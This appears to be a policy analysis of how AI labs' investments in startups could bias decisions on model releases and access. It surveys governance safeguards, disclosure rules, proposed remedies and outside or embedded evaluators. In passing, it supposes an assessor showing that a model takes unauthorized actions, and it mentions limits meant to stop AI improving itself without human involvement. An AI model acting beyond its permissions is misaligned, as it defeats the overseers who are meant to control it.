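In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside groups examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

OpenAI's choice of Goodfire is surprising, because Anthropic, its closest competitor, has invested in the company. A lab's stake in a safety company evidently doesn't always deter rivals. But Goodfire has many other investors, and OpenAI might be warier of a company that Anthropic controlled.

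The protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Cooling-off periods usually restrict people from moving straight between roles when that could create a conflict, for example from assessing a company to working for it. Disclosure would be most useful if it covered shares as well as jobs. OpenAI's report on the GPT-5 biology experiment, for example, did not mention OpenAI's stake in Red Queen Bio.

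Outside assessors make it harder for OpenAI to quietly dismiss bad test results, but they have less influence over what it does next. If an assessor showed that a model takes unauthorized actions, executives would still decide whether a security startup could use the model.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover of its S-1 describes the directors' duty to balance this purpose against other interests, with no exception for safety decisions. When deciding whether to restrict Claude, the directors could therefore legitimately consider Anthropic's roughly $300 million investment in the company that helps businesses adopt it. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore an equivalent stake in such a decision.

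Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent, and its trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested" and to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, through a special class of shares that carries no right to profits.

A trustee with no money in Anthropic has no financial reason to prefer directors who will release models quickly. But the trustees don't make release decisions, and the requirement to be "financially disinterested" applies to them rather than to the directors they elect. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers indirect interests. A trustee who owned no Anthropic shares but had invested in a startup built on Claude could still lose money if Anthropic withdrew a model.

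When Anthropic goes public, a company owned by its seven co-founders will receive a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Those votes also count in elections for the directors that the trust doesn't choose. Like the trust's shares, the share carries no right to profits.

This arrangement strongly protects Anthropic from outside investors. Menlo Ventures might want a release that would help both its Anthropic shares and its startups, but the founders could outvote Menlo and every other investor combined on general matters. Google has even less say because its shares are non-voting.

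Investors can still apply pressure in other ways, such as through the revenue targets attached to part of Google's funding. The public versions of the contracts leave out those targets, according to Rijo. If Anthropic released a model shortly before a deadline, outsiders could not check whether it needed the sales to reach a target.

Mowshowitz criticizes the balance of power between the trust and the founders. He argues that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Employees will have their own class of voting shares, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

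The criticism matters for conflicts of interest because founders and employees of a valuable company usually have much of their wealth in its shares. If the trust tried to slow Anthropic down, the people able to overrule it could be those with the most to lose financially. But both groups would have to agree, and many of them may have joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, so they might be more willing than outside shareholders to give up some profit.

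None of this would much help a trustee worried about a particular startup. The trust can replace directors who repeatedly make bad decisions, but it first has to learn of those decisions, and it might never hear about a choice to give one Anthology Fund company special access to Claude.

### Deals with insiders

US securities rules require a company that files an S-1 to describe significant related-party transactions, which are deals with its directors, officers or large owners, or with firms tied to them. The company must also describe its policy for reviewing these deals. The rules now apply to Anthropic's public filing. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for its own share sale, which is likely to bring closer scrutiny of such deals and of Altman's investments.

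The disclosures should be most useful for transactions. If OpenAI bought electricity from Helion while Altman owned a large part of the company, investors could learn about both the contract and his stake, then ask who had approved the price.

A decision about a model usually isn't a related-party transaction. Suppose an Anthropic director owned part of a medical startup, and the board decided not to withdraw the version of Claude that the startup used. The decision could be worth millions of dollars to the director without counting as one, because Anthropic would have bought nothing from the startup and paid it nothing new. A company's ordinary investment in a startup may not count either, if no insider has an interest in it.

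According to Rijo, the filing's exhibits include a list of Anthropic's subsidiaries, meaning companies it controls. Minority stakes, such as its investment in Goodfire, don't normally belong on that list, so the filing isn't a full list of Anthropic's holdings.

### Google and Microsoft

Alphabet's GV and CapitalG and Microsoft's M12 have separate investment teams, which provides some protection. A GV partner who wanted a model released early would have to persuade people in another part of Alphabet who gain nothing directly from GV's success.

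People on separate teams can still talk to each other, and having separate funds doesn't show whether Google or Microsoft has formal information barriers or recusal rules.

A strict information barrier would be hard to maintain at Google's AI Futures Fund. The fund offers startups early access to DeepMind's models, so its staff have to know which models are coming and when. The main protection would be to let people outside the fund decide whether a model is ready to share.

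### How a startup could still get special treatment

OpenAI gives only approved defenders access to models that can find and exploit software flaws, through a program called Daybreak, according to 日本時事新聞. Suppose a security startup partly owned by OpenAI's second fund applies for access. Its application is borderline because it has weak controls over which of its own customers can use the model.

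The model has already passed its release review. The board committee oversees the general process and probably doesn't see individual applications. The mission-only rule applies to directors, who aren't involved. The employee who handles the application owns no shares in the startup, so an ordinary conflict policy wouldn't require recusal. If the head of the fund asks that employee to review it again, the outcome may depend on whether the employee feels able to refuse.

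Minor decisions like this one are also where a stake could matter most relative to the lab's other interests.

The California memorandum, the Frontier Governance Framework and OpenAI's two 2024 announcements do not require recusal from decisions involving portfolio companies, bar fund staff from seeing release plans, or commit OpenAI to publishing its holdings. OpenAI's undisclosed conflict policy may include some of these safeguards.

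The table shows how each safeguard bears on startup stakes and what it leaves open.

| Safeguard | Who applies it | Does it cover startup stakes? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conflict policy | OpenAI's compliance staff and directors, in the one known case | Personal stakes, at least when OpenAI invests in the same company | Stakes that OpenAI itself owns |
| OpenAI's mission-only rule | Directors | Yes, by its broad wording | Decisions by executives and staff |
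| OpenAI's safety committee | Directors on the committee | Not specifically, but it can stop a release whatever the reason for the pressure | Individual requests for access |
| OpenAI's release reviews | Safety staff, advisers and executives | The Frontier Governance Framework has no such rule | Pressure on the people making close calls |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees | Only indirectly, through the choice of directors | Day-to-day decisions about access and withdrawal |
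| Anthropic's founder and non-voting shares | Shareholders, when they vote | No, but they limit outside investors' votes | Conditions on funding, and the founders' own interests |
| Related-party rules | The company, with disclosure to investors | Deals in which an insider has an interest | Decisions about models that involve no deal |
| Separate funds at Alphabet and Microsoft | Fund managers and parent companies | Yes, by keeping investors apart from model developers | Informal contact and funds that offer early access |

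It is less clear whether these safeguards cover lobbying. If OpenAI opposed a costly rule on medical AI partly to help a startup it owned, its policy staff and senior executives would probably make that decision. The mission-only rule might apply, but only if the question reached the board and OpenAI treated its position on a safety law as a "safety and security" issue. Anthropic's trustees could object to a similar campaign by replacing directors, but that would be a drastic response to a disagreement over one bill.

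## Which further safeguards have been proposed?

Few published proposals directly address AI labs' venture funds. Legal scholars have suggested rules for the boards of AI companies and other rules for corporate investors. People at the labs have called for outside testing of their models. Some of these ideas would also limit how much a lab's stake in a startup could influence the lab's safety decisions. No one is known to have proposed other remedies, such as giving startups outside a lab's portfolio the same early access to models as those in it.

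### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law so that every AI startup must have a board committee on AI safety. They model it on the standing committees that boards of publicly traded companies have for auditing, executive pay and choosing directors. An audit committee includes a financial expert, oversees the accounts and handles complaints about accounting. The safety committee would do similar work on the risks of AI.

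The proposed committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety from universities, AI labs or other companies. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates. The committee would track AI's risks and benefits with help from experts inside and outside the company. It would also recommend compliance rules to the full board, require periodic audits and create a system for holding managers to the rules.

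Fan and Nguyen cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 as evidence that the labs' existing structures don't work. Among them were Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling much more capable future AI. The departures show that some of OpenAI's experts had lost confidence in it, but not that a board committee would have kept them. Fan and Nguyen also don't connect the departures to the venture fund.

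The proposed committee would probably do little about a conflict of interest in a venture fund. Fan and Nguyen criticize OpenAI's first fund earlier in the article, but they don't return to it when they describe the committee's duties. They also don't give the committee power to stop a release, which OpenAI's own safety committee already has. The proposed committee could recommend a rule against fund staff contacting the people who approve access to models, and auditors could then look for breaches. But the proposal doesn't require such a rule, and without one the auditors would have little reason to read a fund manager's emails.

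Choosing the members could also be difficult, because people who know AI safety well may own shares in AI startups. A test of independence that covered only ties to the lab would miss holdings like Nicole Seligman's expected shares in Red Queen Bio.

The law Fan and Nguyen propose would apply to AI startups, so presumably not to Google or Microsoft. A lab could also avoid one state's requirement by reincorporating in another, because a company follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated. Fan and Nguyen admit that the committee would cost startups money they need for building models, but they don't think the burden is too heavy. For a company the size of OpenAI, the cost of three directors would be trivial.

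A different objection is that directors at AI labs already have too much freedom. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarizes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who warn that unelected directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can override shareholders to pursue a social mission. They compare the labs with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream brand that Unilever used to own. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* also calls the two boards' discretion "outsized", and explains it as a counterweight to the pressure for profit.

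This objection has less force against Fan and Nguyen's committee, which would be part of an ordinary board and work for the benefit of shareholders. But shareholders who can replace reckless directors can also replace cautious ones, so making the committee more accountable to investors would make it less able to protect the public from them.

### Fan's rules for corporate investors

Fan proposed a set of practices for corporate venture capital in 2018, before AI labs set up any of their current funds for startups building on their models. Fan mainly wanted to protect startups and their other investors from the corporate investor.

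Several of the proposals concern startups' boards. A corporate investor often has the right to appoint a director, or an observer who attends meetings without voting. Fan recommends that:

- the investor disclose any conflict early, so that its observer can leave the room for that part of the meeting;
- the observer come from a separate subsidiary rather than from the parent company's own staff;
- the investor have procedures to stop the startup's secrets from spreading through the parent company;
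- the investor consider giving its board seat to someone from another investment firm that backs the startup.

These practices could help a startup like Cursor, which competed with one of OpenAI's products. They would do less for the public, because they protect the startup from the lab, while the safety concern is that the lab will favor the startup. Fan points out that a director appointed by a corporate investor owes a legal duty to all the startup's shareholders, not to the investor. An OpenAI employee in that role who took the duty seriously would try to get the startup early access to the next model, which could put pressure on the lab's safety staff.

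Fan also wants parent companies to disclose more about their holdings. By June 2017, for example, General Motors' venture arm had made 32 investments and spent almost 90 percent of a $200 million fund, but the company's 2016 annual and quarterly reports didn't mention the venture arm. The annual report listed $546 million in "private equity and debt investments", but Fan could not tell whether that included the venture arm's holdings.

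Fan suggests that parent companies voluntarily publish how much money the venture arm has, which startups it has backed and how many board seats its staff hold. Fan wanted to help founders judge a potential investor, but the same list would also let outsiders see which startups a lab might be tempted to favor.

### Remedies aimed at the stakes themselves

The table lists seven specific remedies. "Option" means that the idea has no known proponent in the form described.

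| Remedy | Proponent | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the lab's holdings | Fan, as a voluntary step for any corporate investor | Rivals learn the lab's strategy, and executives' private stakes stay hidden |
| Recusal from decisions about models that portfolio companies use | Option; Fan proposes recusal only for directors of startups | The lab may lose people whose expertise it needs |
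| An independent fund manager | Option | The lab learns less from its startups |
| An information barrier between the fund and release plans | Option; Fan's barrier protects startups' secrets | The fund can no longer offer early access |
| Equal model access for startups outside the portfolio | Option | More outsiders may get an unreleased model |
| No carried interest for staff with a say in releases | Option; Fan wants fund managers to receive it | Experienced investors may be harder to hire |
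| No lab stakes in the lab's own evaluators | Anthropic, in effect, by proposing evaluators without financial ties | Small evaluators lose a source of money |

A published list of holdings would be much more useful alongside a record of who received special access. Suppose 200 startups apply for early access to a model, the lab owns part of 20 of them, and it approves 30 applications. If ownership made no difference, we would expect about three of the 30 to be portfolio companies. If 15 were, the lab would need to explain why. The reason might be legitimate, since a venture arm tries to pick well-run startups and those may also have better security. But nobody outside the lab could notice the disparity without both lists. A lab that didn't want to publish them could show them to an auditor.

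Publishing a conflict of interest also doesn't stop anyone from acting on it, and research on stock analysts suggests that outsiders may not make enough allowance for it.

Recusal is easiest to apply when an executive personally owns shares in a startup, but even then the law doesn't always require it. According to Fan, Delaware law lets a director with an interest in a deal take part if the director discloses the interest and certain other conditions are met. Some Delaware lawyers were even advising directors with conflicts to vote, as long as they disclosed everything. A lab that wanted executives to recuse themselves from decisions about models would therefore need its own rule, which would have to define how closely a startup must depend on a model before executives with shares in the startup have to recuse themselves. If the threshold were too low, anyone with broad technology investments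 would have to do so for every major release.

If OpenAI hired an independent firm to manage its second fund, the firm could choose startups without consulting OpenAI's executives, and safety staff would no longer get requests from colleagues who run the fund. OpenAI would still receive the profits, so its financial interest would be the same. Keeping the holdings secret from OpenAI wouldn't work for long, because startups usually announce who has invested in them. A lab might also tire of the arrangement, as some companies have with outside managers.

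An information barrier could keep release dates and test results from fund staff, but startup founders could still call an executive they know. A barrier that blocked messages in both directions could also do harm, because a fund manager who heard that a startup's customers were misusing a model should be able to tell the safety team. A better rule would let warnings through and block requests for favors. Someone would have to tell them apart, though, and some messages are both, such as "Our customers will be stuck with the old, less reliable model."

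Under a sensible version of equal access, the lab would apply the same written criteria to every startup that wants an unreleased model, and someone with no link to the fund would decide. Giving the model to every startup that asked would be reckless if the lab hadn't finished testing it. The lab could remove company names from the applications, though a reviewer might recognize a well-known startup from its product. Equal access would give startups less reason to accept the lab's money in particular, and the lab's stakes might be worth less. Both effects would hurt the lab as an investor, but they aren't a reason to think the public would be worse off.

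Fan recommends paying corporate fund managers carried interest, a share of the fund's profits, so that they will try harder to sell startups or take them public. A lab could follow this advice and still protect its safety decisions by giving those managers no say in releases. A ban on carried interest would then affect only people who both manage the fund and help decide on releases.

Even a strict ban would leave senior executives with a larger incentive, their shares in their own company. An executive who owned 0.1 percent of OpenAI would have shares worth $1.25 billion at its reported valuation. If a release raised that valuation by 1 percent, the executive would gain $12.5 million, more than the fund manager's $8 million in the earlier example of carried interest.

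The rule on evaluators has the most support. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. That wouldn't cover Red Queen Bio, since OpenAI holds shares in Red Queen Bio. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic has also proposed legislation that would require each developer of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to that developer. Read literally, this would cover ownership in either direction. Red Queen Bio could not be OpenAI's required evaluator. Goodfire could not be Anthropic's if Anthropic still held shares in Goodfire, but it could evaluate OpenAI.

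Paying an evaluator also creates a financial tie, and a lab that chooses its own could look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. If labs don't choose their evaluators, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report has less reason to fear losing work. A ban on labs investing in evaluators could still make it harder for new ones to get started, and governments or donors might have to fund them instead.

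### What competition, securities and whistleblower law could add

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, generally prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It could apply if an OpenAI executive joined the board of a startup that competed with Codex. Venture arms can hold many board seats; Fan counted 75 for Alphabet's GV. But section 8 doesn't stop a lab from owning shares in a competitor. It also doesn't apply to a startup that buys the lab's models but competes with none of its products, though such a startup may have the most to lose if the lab withdraws a model.

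The Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 report on AI partnerships examined large cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. One concern was that such deals could make it harder for an AI developer to switch cloud providers. A startup that takes a lab's money and builds on its models could find it similarly hard to switch to another lab's models. The report covered competition rather than safety and set no rules for such deals.

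Competition and safety can also conflict. A lab might give a powerful cybersecurity model to a startup it partly owns but refuse a rival startup with weaker safeguards. The rival may complain that the lab is protecting its investment. To avoid an antitrust case, the lab could give both startups access, which would put the public at greater risk than if the lab had never owned the stake. Clear written criteria would make a refusal easier to defend.

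Securities law is a weak way to learn what a lab owns. Fan found that the main US disclosure rules, Regulation S-K and Regulation S-X, let listed companies report venture investments in ways that are hard to follow. *Corporate venture capital, disclosure, and financial reporting* examines why some parent companies give much more detail in their filings than others. The rules exist to inform investors, and OpenAI's second fund is too small to matter much to someone deciding whether to buy OpenAI's shares. After it goes public, OpenAI might therefore have to explain its AMD warrant but still say very little about which startups it has invested in.

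AI safety laws already require a different kind of disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are documents on a model's abilities and risks. California's law, SB 53, passed in 2025. Readers can learn from a system card which dangers the lab tested for, but not whether a portfolio company was waiting for the model.

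That source may well be an employee. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed legislation includes whistleblower protection, which could help someone who saw a fund manager press the safety team to approve a model. Such protection works best when the employee can point to a broken rule. If a lab has never told its fund managers to stay out of access decisions, a manager who calls about one has broken no rule. Labs or lawmakers would need to write that rule before the protection could help much.

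### Outside testing

Recusal rules and lists of holdings only work if someone has identified the interest that might distort a decision. Outside testing avoids this problem. If a lab estimates the risk of a release at 2 percent and a competent tester puts it at 3 percent, the tester's figure is useful whether the lab's error came from a stake in a startup, the need for revenue, rivalry with another lab or an honest mistake.

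Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, or started using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
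- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test these models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
- **Speed limits.** A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that AI doesn't end up improving itself without human involvement.
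- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. Amodei argues that such voluntary steps aren't enough, because a single company that ignored them could put the public at risk.

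The power to block a release would matter most for major models. A government official has no stake in Harvey or Cursor and doesn't need to know that OpenAI's fund invested in them. But licensed testers would probably never see a security startup's application for special access, while an embedded evaluator might. With access close to an employee's, the evaluator could read it and ask, for example, why a refusal had become an approval after the head of the fund called. Amodei doesn't say in his summary that evaluators should look into such cases, so a law would need to give them that job explicitly.

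How much an embedded evaluator can do depends on who can remove it. When Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, Anthropic promised to adopt the idea at once, and by October it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank regulators who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants.

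The terms of an earlier METR review support part of this criticism. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expected different terms in future. Veto and redaction rights can still make reviewers more careful about what they write, even if the company never uses them. Legislation could remove these rights and make access permanent, but it couldn't do much about friendships between evaluators and the people they evaluate.

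Lawmakers would also need somebody to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework proposed by OpenAI because the measurement methods, danger thresholds and institutions for assessing models mostly did not exist yet. A law passed too early could leave a few overworked groups approving models by a deadline, and a lab could then present a hurried review as proof of safety.

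David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has made the best-known objection to Amodei's plan. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the rules create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

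Sacks has a point about costs. A $20 million testing program would be 2 percent of sales for a rival that sold $1 billion a year, but only 0.04 percent for OpenAI if it sold $50 billion. If the expense drove smaller labs out of the market, startups would have fewer models to choose from and would depend more on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Withdrawing a model would then hurt those startups more, so the labs that owned part of them would have a stronger reason not to do it.

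The argument about small custom models is weaker, since Amodei's testing requirements apply to frontier models. Lawmakers could also set the threshold high enough to exempt most startups. That would carry a risk, though, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards, as AI safety advocates have long warned.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related doubt about Amodei's position. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A company in the lead may benefit if everyone has to slow down. That is a good reason for people outside Anthropic to write the rules, but a weak argument against government testing, which would also apply to Anthropic.

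These proposals may not become federal law soon. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.
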